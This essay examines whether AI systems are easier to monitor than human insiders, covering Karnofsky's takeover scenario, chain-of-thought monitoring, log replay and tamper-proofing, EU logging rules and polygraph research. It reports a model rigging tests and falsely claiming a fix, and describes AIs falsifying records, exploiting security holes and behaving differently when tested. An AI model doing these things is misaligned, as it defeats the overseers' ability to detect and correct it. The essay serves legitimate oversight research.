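# Whether AI systems are easier to watch than people, and whether that offsets their advantages

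## The argument that AI systems are easier to watch than people

An agent is legible to the extent that an observer can find out what it did, and why, by recording or inspecting it. People are only partly legible. An employer can see what an employee does at work but has to guess what the employee thinks. An AI system runs on somebody's computers, which can store every instruction it receives and every word it produces. Many systems also write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can examine the numbers a system computes along the way. Some writers on AI risk consider this legibility a weakness for AI systems in any conflict with their makers, and use it to answer the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe without being smarter than the best humans.

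### Human-level AI in very large numbers

That argument rests on digital advantages, the benefits of being software. A developer can copy a program at will and run it fast, and its copies can coordinate, even if none of them is cleverer than a person. Holden Karnofsky made the case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. Earlier treatments, such as Nick Bostrom's, had imagined a machine vastly more intelligent than its opponents. Karnofsky instead supposed that AIs have roughly human abilities and coordinate, for whatever reason, to overthrow humanity. He asked whether they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

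His answer depends on how many of them there would be, which he estimated with a short calculation based on a report by Ajeya Cotra. It assumes that around 2036 a developer trains one system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the developer then uses as much computation to run copies as it used for training, it gets 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. That is about 300 million years, enough for several hundred million copies to work for about a year each. Karnofsky noted that this is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

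The number of copies depends only on the ratio of training cost to running cost. Karnofsky's running cost is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training cost would cut the total to about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the personnel of the US armed forces. He also says the report's central assumptions together would make his number larger, because they put the arrival of such a system later. He treated several hundred million as a starting point. AIs that can do skilled work can earn money, rent more hardware and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so the population could reach billions.

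Karnofsky illustrated the threat by asking readers to imagine a huge and growing group of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

### The reply that these AIs live on machines that record them

Karnofsky's AIs would be easier to watch than the people on another planet to whom they are compared, who could meet and plan where nobody on Earth could listen. The AIs would start out on servers that belong to the people they are plotting against, and those servers could keep a copy of everything, including what the AIs write to one another.

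Karnofsky did consider a related objection, that humans could simply unplug the servers. He agreed that this would make things harder for the AIs, but thought a large population of them would probably still find a way to safety. They might, for instance, recruit human allies to rent servers, or make machines appear to be doing useful work while they did something else. People would also need to notice a reason to unplug the servers, so this objection depends on a claim about how well they can watch AIs.

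Karnofsky was more hopeful about that prior claim. His later Cold Takes post, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, starts from the difficulty that an AI that behaves well looks the same from outside as one that is good at appearing to behave well. His example is the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while he ran a sophisticated doping operation. He hoped researchers could get around this with "digital neuroscience," learning to read an AI's aims directly from its "digital brain" instead of inferring them from its conduct. He described several possible levels of success, from nothing useful to rewriting the brain.

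Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, took the point further in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said that a conspiracy is "astonishingly difficult" from the AIs' perspective. Training keeps adjusting an AI towards whatever its human evaluators rate highly, so the conspirators would have to keep producing excellent work on every task, including, in his example, convincing plans for putting down a robot rebellion. Meanwhile, developers might build "neural lie detectors", tools that examine the network itself to tell whether it is lying.

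Patel objected that a man who gets a shock each time a lie detector catches him will learn to lie better. Shulman replied that a polygraph picks up bodily signs that people can learn to control, and that developers could test whether a neural lie detector has the same fault by training an AI to beat it. He also asked Patel to imagine running his podcast as a front for a foreign government while paid observers watched him constantly. Instead of simply remembering his real motives, Patel would have to keep inventing details to support a false account of them, and over a whole life he would give some of the deception away.

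Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made the broader claim in 2023 that AIs are easier to control than humans. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024) quotes him as saying that "AI is ultimately a lot easier to control than people are." People who disagree with his camp on much else have accepted part of this claim. In a comment under a post by Steven Byrnes, Sam Marks agreed that developers have advantages with neural networks that nobody has with humans. He listed access to the internals, better control over inputs, training environments and rewards, and easier research into which methods work.

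Much of what Shulman and Pope rely on goes beyond watching. When Patel brought up a communist spy in the Manhattan Project, who could do good physics and still pass on secrets, Shulman answered that nobody was rewiring the spy's brain each time he helped or hindered the project. His answer describes an advantage in changing an agent. Legibility is the narrower claim that people can find out what the agent is up to, and it can hold even where control fails. A developer may see clearly that a system misbehaves without knowing how to train it to stop.

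### What a language model is and how it acts

Most of the AI systems at issue today are built on language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so a page of writing takes many hundreds of runs.

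The model contains a neural network made up of layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, by trial and error. Cold Takes describes how someone who looks inside the network to find out why it made a certain choice mostly sees a vast set of numbers. The weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The network also computes a different set of numbers, called activations, afresh as it processes each input, with each layer working on the output of the layer before.

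A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tool calls, in which it writes a request in an agreed format, such as to run a program or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads on its next run. An AI agent, in current usage, is a system that works through a task this way with little supervision.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes in words before it answers or acts. Users first obtained it by asking models to think out loud, and developers now train "reasoning models" to do it at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why models need this text for long calculations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading systems, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer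 can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. Any calculation with enough successive steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory, much as written notes do for someone multiplying two long numbers. The paper adds that people can understand this text by default, because models learn their habits of expression from human language.

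### Three kinds of legibility

A monitor is a person, a program or another AI model that reads the records an AI system leaves and flags anything suspicious. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, lists what a developer can give a monitor to read: the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output, its activations and its chain of thought. These fall into three kinds, and each helps a monitor understand the AI in a different way.

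The most ordinary evidence of what an AI system did is a record of its inputs and actions. This includes the instructions and documents it received, its tool calls, the results that came back and its final answer. Like any computer log, the record shows what happened, but a reader has to work out the reasons.

A run's transcript is the stored record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The readable reasoning, called the chain of thought, can show why a model acted as it did when its actions alone leave that unclear. Guan and colleagues gave models coding tasks with no honest solution, so a model whose code passed all the tests must have tampered with something. One model rigged the tests and told the user that it had made the fix. Its reasoning showed no sign of a problem, so a reader has only the rigged tests and the false report as evidence. In another run, the model wrote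 while deciding what to do that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating" (monkey patching is altering a program's behaviour as it runs), which is close to an admission.

Inspecting activations can reveal the most, since everything the network computes passes through them, whether or not it is written down. Activations are also the hardest to use. They can't be read like text, and researchers need special tools to connect patterns of numbers with something like deception. Whether this access makes a network a "white box" in any useful sense is disputed. Fewer people have the access, too. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a business renting a model whose weights stay with the provider can check outputs, tool calls and logs, but generally has to trust the provider for whatever the activations might show.

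### The argument in steps

Put together, the reply to Karnofsky runs as follows.

1. Developers can record what AI systems do and think.
2. Observers can understand the record.
3. Someone reads it in time and is able to act on it.
4. All of this stays true of the AI systems that would be dangerous.
5. So legibility offsets some of the digital advantages.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The first depends partly on storage, but it also assumes that the people doing the recording still control the computers. Shulman raised this problem himself with Patel. The tools for supervising an AI are software, and an AI that could break into the computers running them could change their output so that its owners kept seeing good reports.

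Understanding a record depends on the reader as well as the text. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will do harm. They give the example of a model that reports its reasoning truthfully in French to a monitor that knows no French and so cannot use the information. A text can also be clear but misleading, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether a person can follow the reasoning from whether that reasoning actually produced the answer, which is called faithfulness. The second premise may not require full faithfulness. Guan and colleagues hold that a monitor can do its job with an incomplete account, as long as the account reveals the property the monitor is looking for.

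The third premise is about people, money and time, and its central quantity is coverage, the share of an AI system's activity that a monitor reads. Assigning one human reader to each of Karnofsky's copies would take 5–10% of the world's working-age population, so software would do most of the reading. Timing also matters because agents act in the world. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that humans or software oversee agents in real time, somewhat as social media companies filter abusive posts. One reason it gives is that an agent may do something consequential without its user knowing.

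Most of the open disagreement concerns the fourth premise, since all the evidence comes from systems that have not caused a catastrophe. Korbak and colleagues, who want developers to use chain-of-thought monitoring, warn that it may be fragile because new training methods or designs could take the readable reasoning away. *But some AIs partly think in English*, from the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that predicts disaster, goes much further. It argues that an AI could write reasoning that does not reflect its real thinking, or text that only other AIs can follow, and that even if engineers froze every AI they caught with a suspicious thought, the rest would still be unlikely to be friendly. The premise is less demanding in Karnofsky's scenario, though, because it has to hold for very large numbers of AIs of about human ability rather than for a superintelligence.

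The conclusion requires only that AI conspirators be easier to detect than human ones, by enough to offset part of the advantage they get from copying, speed and coordination. Someone can accept that and still be worried. Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day, in the same conversation in which he described how difficult a robot conspiracy would be.

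## What a record of an AI's inputs and actions contains

The reply to Karnofsky depends on developers being able to record what an AI system does. Recording an agent built on a language model mostly means saving text, and the software that passes text to and from the model can save a copy as it runs.

### What one run leaves behind

For a single run of an agent, the software can store:

- the exact version of the model, and of the software that carries out its tool calls
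- every input, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, and any documents or images
- the sampling settings, which govern how the software picks each token from the probabilities the model computes
- each tool call, word for word, with the reply that came back
- everything else the model wrote, including its final answer
- the time of each event

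Written reasoning, where the model produces any, belongs in the transcript too. An investigator can learn a good deal without it, though.

For a model with no other memory, this list covers everything it perceived and everything it did. The reason lies in how the model computes. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, …, xₜ for the tokens so far, then

P(next token) = f(θ, x₁, …, xₜ)

and nothing else enters the calculation. Because the weights stay fixed, nothing from last Tuesday's work carries over into today's. The agent can read a file or delete a folder only through a tool call, so both end up in the log. An employer who wanted the same for a clerk would need a copy of every page the clerk had ever read.

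A complete record of a model's input doesn't show which parts of it affected the output. If the input included a warning, for example, the log would look the same whether the warning changed the output or had no effect.

The list leaves out the activations because, for most purposes, anyone who has the weights and the text can compute them again later. Leaving them out saves a lot of space. A model with 80 layers that passes 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next produces more than 650,000 numbers for every token, and a token may be three letters long.

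### Running the agent again

An investigator who has the log and the model's weights can replay the run by feeding the recorded text back through the model one step at a time. Tool replies come from the log, not the live tools, so the replay doesn't resend an email the agent sent. At each step, the investigator can see the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. If an agent deleted a folder, for example, the investigator can check whether the model gave that command a probability close to 1 or gave several commands similar probabilities. The original log of words and actions doesn't include this information.

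Replay is more useful when the investigator changes one input. Suppose an agent turned down a loan application. The investigator can change the applicant's name, leave everything else the same, and run the agent again from the same point. If the agent's decisions change, the name affected them. Each attempt starts from the same state because the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts. The investigator can also restart from the middle of a run as easily as from the beginning. A loan officer can't be tested this way, because they would remember the first application.

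A log that is complete enough to read may not be complete enough to rerun. After the change, the agent may make a tool call that it never made in the original run, so the log has no reply to it. The investigator then has to invent a reply or get one from a working copy of the files and databases as they stood at the time.

An investigator can also test copies of the model in constructed situations instead of studying the original run. For example, one copy might find an administrator's password in a file it had no reason to open, while another gets the same task with the password removed. The copies share the same weights, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the situation or from chance. A developer can try thousands of situations at once. How far the results apply to real work depends on how closely the situations resemble it. A payments server with only three customers may be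 recognisable as a fake, and a model could behave differently when its input contains signs of a test.

### Why identical settings can give different outputs

All of this would be tidier if the same input always gave the same output. Part of the variation is deliberate. The model gives each possible next token a score, zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

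T is a setting called temperature. At a high temperature the probabilities are more even, and the software draws a token from them at random. To repeat the draw, an investigator needs the random seed, the starting value from which the computer generated its random numbers. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token. At zero the software takes that token, so chance should play no part.

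In practice, a model can still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of the Qwen models 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City". Each new token depends on the text before it, so once two answers differ by one token, the rest can differ more.

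The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first sum is rounded back to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In a demonstration in the post, adding eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different totals.

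Rounding would give the same result every time if the computer always added numbers in the same order. The order varies with how busy the server is, because a server handles many requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the arithmetic depends on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines rejected another common explanation, that graphics chips work on many parts of a sum in parallel and add whichever part finishes first. When its researchers repeatedly multiplied the same two tables of numbers on such a chip, the results were identical to the last digit. A change in order usually has no noticeable effect, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can decide between them.

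The researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers then came out the same. The new arithmetic is slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. The post doesn't describe either version as fully optimised.

Exact replay needs the same weights, text, sampling settings, seed, type of chip and software version. The arithmetic must also give the same results however busy the server is, and whether the server processes a long text all at once or one token at a time. The last condition is easy to overlook, but it matters because an investigator who wants the activations will usually feed in the whole transcript at once, whereas the model wrote its part token by token. A customer who rents a model from a provider controls only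 the text and some of the settings.

The log still shows what the model wrote in the original run, but reruns with changed inputs are harder to interpret. If an investigator removes a document and the agent behaves differently, the cause may be the missing document or a busier server. To find out which, the investigator can run each version many times and compare how often the behaviour appears.

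Rare behaviour takes many reruns to detect. If an agent went wrong in 8 runs out of 1,000, as often as the model wrote "New York City", and the reruns were independent, a hundred reruns would miss it about 45% of the time (0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45).

### An agent edits a payment script

A made-up case shows how far this kind of evidence goes. A company's payment script holds back any payment above €10,000 until a person approves it. The company is switching its accounts from euros to cents and asks an agent to update the script. The new limit should be 1,000,000 cents. The agent writes 10,000,000, which is €100,000, and payments of €60,000 start going out with no approval. The log looks like this:

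| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Instruction | Convert the payment script from euros to cents |
| 14:02:31 | File read | The script, with the limit at 10000 |
| 14:02:48 | File read | The payments policy, which requires approval above €10,000 |
| 14:03:20 | File edit | Limit changed from 10000 to 10000000 |
| 14:03:41 | Command | The script's automatic tests, all 12 of which pass |
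| 14:04:05 | Final message | "All amounts are now in cents. Tests pass." |

This record is enough to answer many questions. The agent made the change, at a known time, and the company can see the exact line to repair. The correct limit was in the agent's input, because it had opened the policy half a minute earlier. The instruction didn't call for a higher limit, and neither file contained a planted order to raise it, a common way for outsiders to hijack an agent. The tests passed because none of them used a payment between €10,000 and €100,000.

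The agent may have miscounted the zeros or raised the limit on purpose, and either would produce the same six entries. The difference doesn't matter for repairing the script. But the company presumably has other copies of the same model at work, and if one copy did this deliberately, the rest may do it too.

Reruns can help narrow down the cause. The investigator might restart 1,000 copies just before the edit and find that 6 of them add the extra zero. She could then ask for a conversion from kilograms to grams in a script unrelated to money. If the extra zero appears there about as often, the model is probably just careless with zeros. She could also vary which invoices are unpaid. If the zero appears only when a certain supplier has a €60,000 invoice outstanding, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

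Even clear results from the reruns wouldn't establish why the agent raised the limit. An agent that raised the limit only when its input gave no hint of a test would write the correct number in every rerun that contained such a hint. The agent's actions alone can make an innocent explanation more or less likely, but the investigator needs its written reasoning or its activations to learn why it acted.

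### Where the record is missing or weak

The example so far assumes that somebody kept the log, but the company that makes the model often keeps nothing. Some providers sell access under contracts that forbid them to store a customer's inputs or outputs after returning an answer, which suits customers with medical or legal secrets. The customer can still keep its own log and investigate its own payment script, but the provider can't look for problems that recur across customers. If the same extra zero had turned up at forty companies in a month, each would see one odd edit, and the provider would have no stored transcripts to compare.

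Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own hardware, as Thinking Machines did with Qwen. Runs are easiest to replay under this arrangement because the operator can keep the same weights and software for as long as it likes, whereas a provider may withdraw an old version of a rented model. But this is also where outside oversight is hardest. The developer never sees the runs, and the operator decides whether to keep a log, which an operator with bad intentions is unlikely to want.

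A log also records only what happens in the environment it covers. It shows that the agent sent an email and that the mail server accepted it, but not what the recipient then did. In the payment case, the agent finished at 14:04, and the damage came later, when the script ran without it. The payments appear in the bank's records. This problem is constant with agents that write programs, because a single logged command can start a program that takes thousands of steps, and the agent's log contains only what the program printed at the end. To trace the consequences, an investigator has to combine the agent's log with the records of every other system the agent touched, which is possible only if those systems keep records and their owners will share them.

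When an agent has long-lived memory, the log of one run may not hold everything an investigator needs. Many agents keep notes in a file and read them at the start of the next job. The later run's log includes the notes, because they enter the model as text, but not the reason they were written. Suppose the agent that edited the payment script had found a note from March reading "limits in this project need an extra zero". The explanation for the edit would then lie in the March run, which may have been for a different task and a different user. The investigator would also need the older logs, a way to tell which run wrote which note, and earlier versions of any note the agent has since overwritten.

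The most serious weakness is that the agent may be able to change the log. An agent working on a company's computers often has permission to edit files there, which may include the log. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs make a company's servers appear to be doing useful work, which would require falsifying records on a large scale. He suggested in his Cold Takes post that they could do this through security holes, which he thought were widespread and within the reach of reasonably competent people. The deception might only have to last until the AIs had recruited some key human allies.

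Known techniques make tampering harder. The software that carries out the tool calls can write the log itself, recording each request before acting on it, and can send the entries to a separate machine to which the agent has no access. It can also chain the entries together. For each entry it computes a short fingerprint from the entry's contents and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

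H is a function that gives a completely different result if even one character of its input changes. Altering the 14:03 edit in the payment log therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. An intruder in full control of the logging machine could recompute the whole chain, so somebody has to keep a recent fingerprint elsewhere for comparison. The chain also can't reveal an action that the software never logged. These measures protect a record from an agent that stays within or close to its permissions, but against the AIs in Karnofsky's story, they are only as secure as the machines that run them.

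### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

So far, whoever runs an AI system has decided whether to keep a log. The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, which are of two main kinds. The first is systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

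The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their whole lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, or that help the provider and the user to monitor it. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Other systems need a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article doesn't expressly require a full transcript with every input and tool call, so a provider could probably comply with much less.

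Article 19, in the unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period. Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's own control, so a provider whose model runs on a customer's hardware may have no logs to keep, though the customer does. Six months is short for an agent with long-lived memory. If an organisation deleted its logs at the minimum, then by October it would have lost the record of the run in which the agent wrote the March note.

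None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them without changing the wording of the three articles. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reasons are that the technical standards are late and that member states have been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

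The amendments also exempt some systems for longer. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting Article 12. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The Commission can limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to Annex I products where other safety laws give equal protection. The main regime no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the separate machinery law.

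The agent in the payment example would probably fall outside these duties even after 2027, because Annex III does not list editing a company's software as a high-risk use. The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, so its logging rules cover a simple program that ranks job applicants but may not cover a general-purpose agent with access to a company's servers.

The amendments also contain a power that may reach further. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, now has sole charge of most systems in which one company makes both the model and the product built on it. It can demand access to those systems and order their operators to keep any data it considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. Such an order could preserve full transcripts, but only those the operator had not already deleted.

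## How closely human agents can be watched

If a human programmer had added the extra zero to the payment script, the company would have had a similar log, because software teams routinely keep a history of who changed which line. The edit would have been easy to find, but almost all of the circumstances around it would have been harder to recover than if an AI system had made it.

The programmer's work computer may record that she opened the payments policy, but it can't show whether she read it or what a colleague told her over lunch. An agent's log can contain every word that reached the model. The computer keeps a better record of what she does than of what she reads or hears, because most office work now passes through computers, but it misses anything she does away from it. She could photograph a customer list with her own phone, whereas an agent needs a tool call for anything it does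 beyond writing text.

Two employees planning a fraud can talk in a car park without leaving a record, whereas AI agents have to send each other text through a computer system whose operator can keep a copy, although the operator may miss some of its meaning. Employees may also run into debt or meet a competitor outside work, and their employer will probably never know. A model computes only when somebody's hardware runs it, but that hardware may be serving another customer, whose logs the employer can't see.

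The difference between watching an AI agent and watching a person is smaller when it comes to memory. The programmer has years of experience that her employer can't read. An agent with no stored notes remembers nothing from earlier jobs, but its weights hold whatever training put there, and nobody can print that out as text. In this respect, a company that deploys a model it didn't train is in much the same position as one that hires a stranger. The company can make up for some of this ignorance by rerunning the agent, which an employer can't do with the programmer.

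People are easier to understand than AI systems in at least one way. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies personnel security methods to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) point out that more than a century of research informs our understanding of human behaviour, and that nothing comparable exists for AI systems. An investigator who learns that a programmer's brother owns the supplier has a motive straight away. With a model, she would have to guess what might count as a motive.

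### How organisations watch their insiders

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". The insider misuses access that the organisation granted.

Organisations vet people before granting that access. About four million people hold US security clearances, according to a retired FBI special agent, Kelly (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*. The investigators who vet them sometimes go back to an applicant's eighteenth year and question the neighbours. Even a perfect check couldn't find a betrayal that hasn't started, and Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after they joined, rather than joining with hostile intentions.

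Organisations also limit what each insider can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, someone who works on one project can't open the payroll. Access logs record who used which system. These limits tend to weaken over time. Staff who change jobs often keep their old permissions, which security specialists call privilege creep, and colleagues help one another get around the rules. Shlegeris said Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, had asked colleagues for their passwords, claiming he needed them for his work. Kelly wouldn't discuss the case, but he said sharing a password would no longer be enough, because secure systems now require a second proof of identity.

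An organisation may require a second person to approve risky actions. A colleague who reviewed the payment script before its release might have spotted the extra zero, but might also have been in a hurry or involved in the plan.

Anomaly detection is meant to catch what gets past these controls. Software learns each user's normal pattern and raises an alert when it changes, as when a clerk who usually opens forty files a day opens four thousand. Someone then has to investigate. Kelly described US government teams that do this work on the assumption that an insider is already present. The government began requiring such teams in every agency that handles secrets after Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks, and the reform was still under way when Snowden's leak came. The teams' work is harder because most violations come from people who take shortcuts to get their jobs done. A patient insider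 can also avoid raising an alert by copying no more files a day than she normally opens.

There is little evidence of how well any of this works. Martin and Mercer call the evidence base "flimsy", and neither they nor Kelly give a detection rate for vetting, second approvals or anomaly detection. When Shlegeris asked whether the US government is good at stopping insiders, Kelly said he didn't think anybody knew. The small number of cases in the news proves little, because the most capable insiders may never be found. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, urges the government to deal with AI insiders as it has "successfully done" with human ones. The paper gives no figures for that success, and Kelly's answer is a reason to doubt that anyone has them.

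### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph is employers' closest substitute for observing what an employee is thinking, and researchers have tested it for decades. It records heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether US agencies should use polygraphs to screen staff. The committee measured accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most using mock crimes. Among people untrained in beating the test, the polygraph distinguished lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. The committee judged that it would almost certainly do worse at screening, where there is no particular incident to ask about and the questions are vague. An employee asked "Did you ever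 reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not be sure whether the honest answer is yes.

To show what this means in practice, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than a real polygraph could achieve. An index of 0.90 means that if you pick one liar and one truthful person at random, the liar has the more suspicious result 90% of the time. The examiner still has to choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The committee worked out two choices:

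| Test result | Sensitive setting: spies | Sensitive setting: loyal staff | Sensitive setting: total | Strict setting: spies | Strict setting: loyal staff | Strict setting: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The sensitive setting catches eight spies but also flags 1,598 loyal employees. The strict setting clears nearly all the loyal employees, but it also clears eight spies, who carry on working. It still classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, so overall accuracy is a misleading measure of how well it detects spies.

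The trouble comes from how rare spies are. If s is the share of spies, d the share of spies who fail the test and f the share of loyal staff who fail it, then

P(spy | fail) = s·d / (s·d + (1 − s)·f)

At the sensitive setting, s is 0.001, d is 0.8 and f is about 0.16, so only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees were spies instead, the same test would catch 800 of them and wrongly flag 1,440 loyal employees, so more than one in three of those who failed would be spies. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a more accurate test.

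As the committee noted, doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they then give a more accurate test to patients who test positive, or the first test is far better than a polygraph. The polygraph has no such follow-up. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor for rare AI misconduct, but an investigator can read the log of a flagged AI run and rerun it, which together make a better second test than anything available for the 1,606 flagged employees.

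The National Research Council also warned that a trained spy might beat the polygraph, since people can deliberately alter everything it measures. It concluded that the test wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their employees, though it thought the polygraph might deter some spies and prompt others to confess. Those benefits depend on people believing in the test, and officials who believe in it may relax other precautions. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories the review was concerned with, ended general polygraph screening of applicants and staff in October 2006 (Cumming 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

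### What people know about their own reasons

The company could simply ask the programmer why she changed the limit. She might lie. She might also answer honestly and be wrong.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey that asked 52 passers-by to judge the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewers suggested it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

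In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the hints raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

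Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour are often working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as a stranger might. Such explanations therefore tend to be right when the real cause is obvious. The two psychologists acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that position may have been only one influence among several. They also noted that the questions came after the choice, and that people might do better if a researcher coached them in observing their own thoughts and interrupted them mid-decision.

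Later researchers collected reasons that could not have produced the choice. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) had people pick the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. In the group's first study, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In a second study, the researchers compared 163 explanations of swapped choices, such as "I like big eyes", with 228 explanations of real ones. An analysis of word frequencies and meanings found very few differences, so a listener would have had little chance of telling which explanations were false.

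Researchers still dispute what this shows about introspection in general. Johansson and colleagues describe the debate that followed Nisbett and Wilson's paper as having stalled without a result. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which introspection is about, with the causes of that process, such as the position of the stockings. This may successfully defend introspection, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because she usually wants to know the cause.

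Human testimony is therefore a low standard for a model's written reasoning to meet. Martin and Mercer similarly argue that a chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer, but that people's explanations of themselves have the same fault. A model writes its reasoning before it acts, while the programmer gives hers when somebody asks. The model's reasoning is also easier to check. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only across the whole group, and they couldn't tell whether it had swayed any one shopper. A researcher can show a model descriptions of the same four pairs in all 24 orders and see whether its choice follows the position.

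### The case that AI insiders are harder to find

Martin and Mercer nevertheless expect AI insiders to be harder to catch than human ones. They say this without qualification in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. In their longer paper, they say only that it might be true. An AI works faster than a person, takes in more information and is better at finding patterns in it. Its training data may have included every known insider case. It is also strange to human observers, who don't know what warning signs to look for.

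An AI's speed leaves less time to stop it, but doesn't shorten the record of what it did. Kelly's examples of what can turn an employee include money problems, relationship problems and resentment of the organisation, and a model has no finances to check for warning signs. The lack of such signs may not be a great loss, because Martin and Mercer themselves say that specialists are still struggling to find signs that reliably predict betrayal in people.

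An AI's knowledge of past cases is a better reason for concern. An AI that had learned how investigators caught earlier insiders could choose sabotage that looks like a slip, such as an extra zero, and nobody would look twice at it even in a complete log. Martin and Mercer may well be right that an AI insider would be harder to notice in the first place. Once somebody is suspicious, though, an AI is easier to investigate than a person, because the investigator has a fuller log and can test as many copies as she can afford to run. The commentary doesn't take this into account. The longer paper comes closer, since it describes language models as endlessly patient subjects for automated tests.

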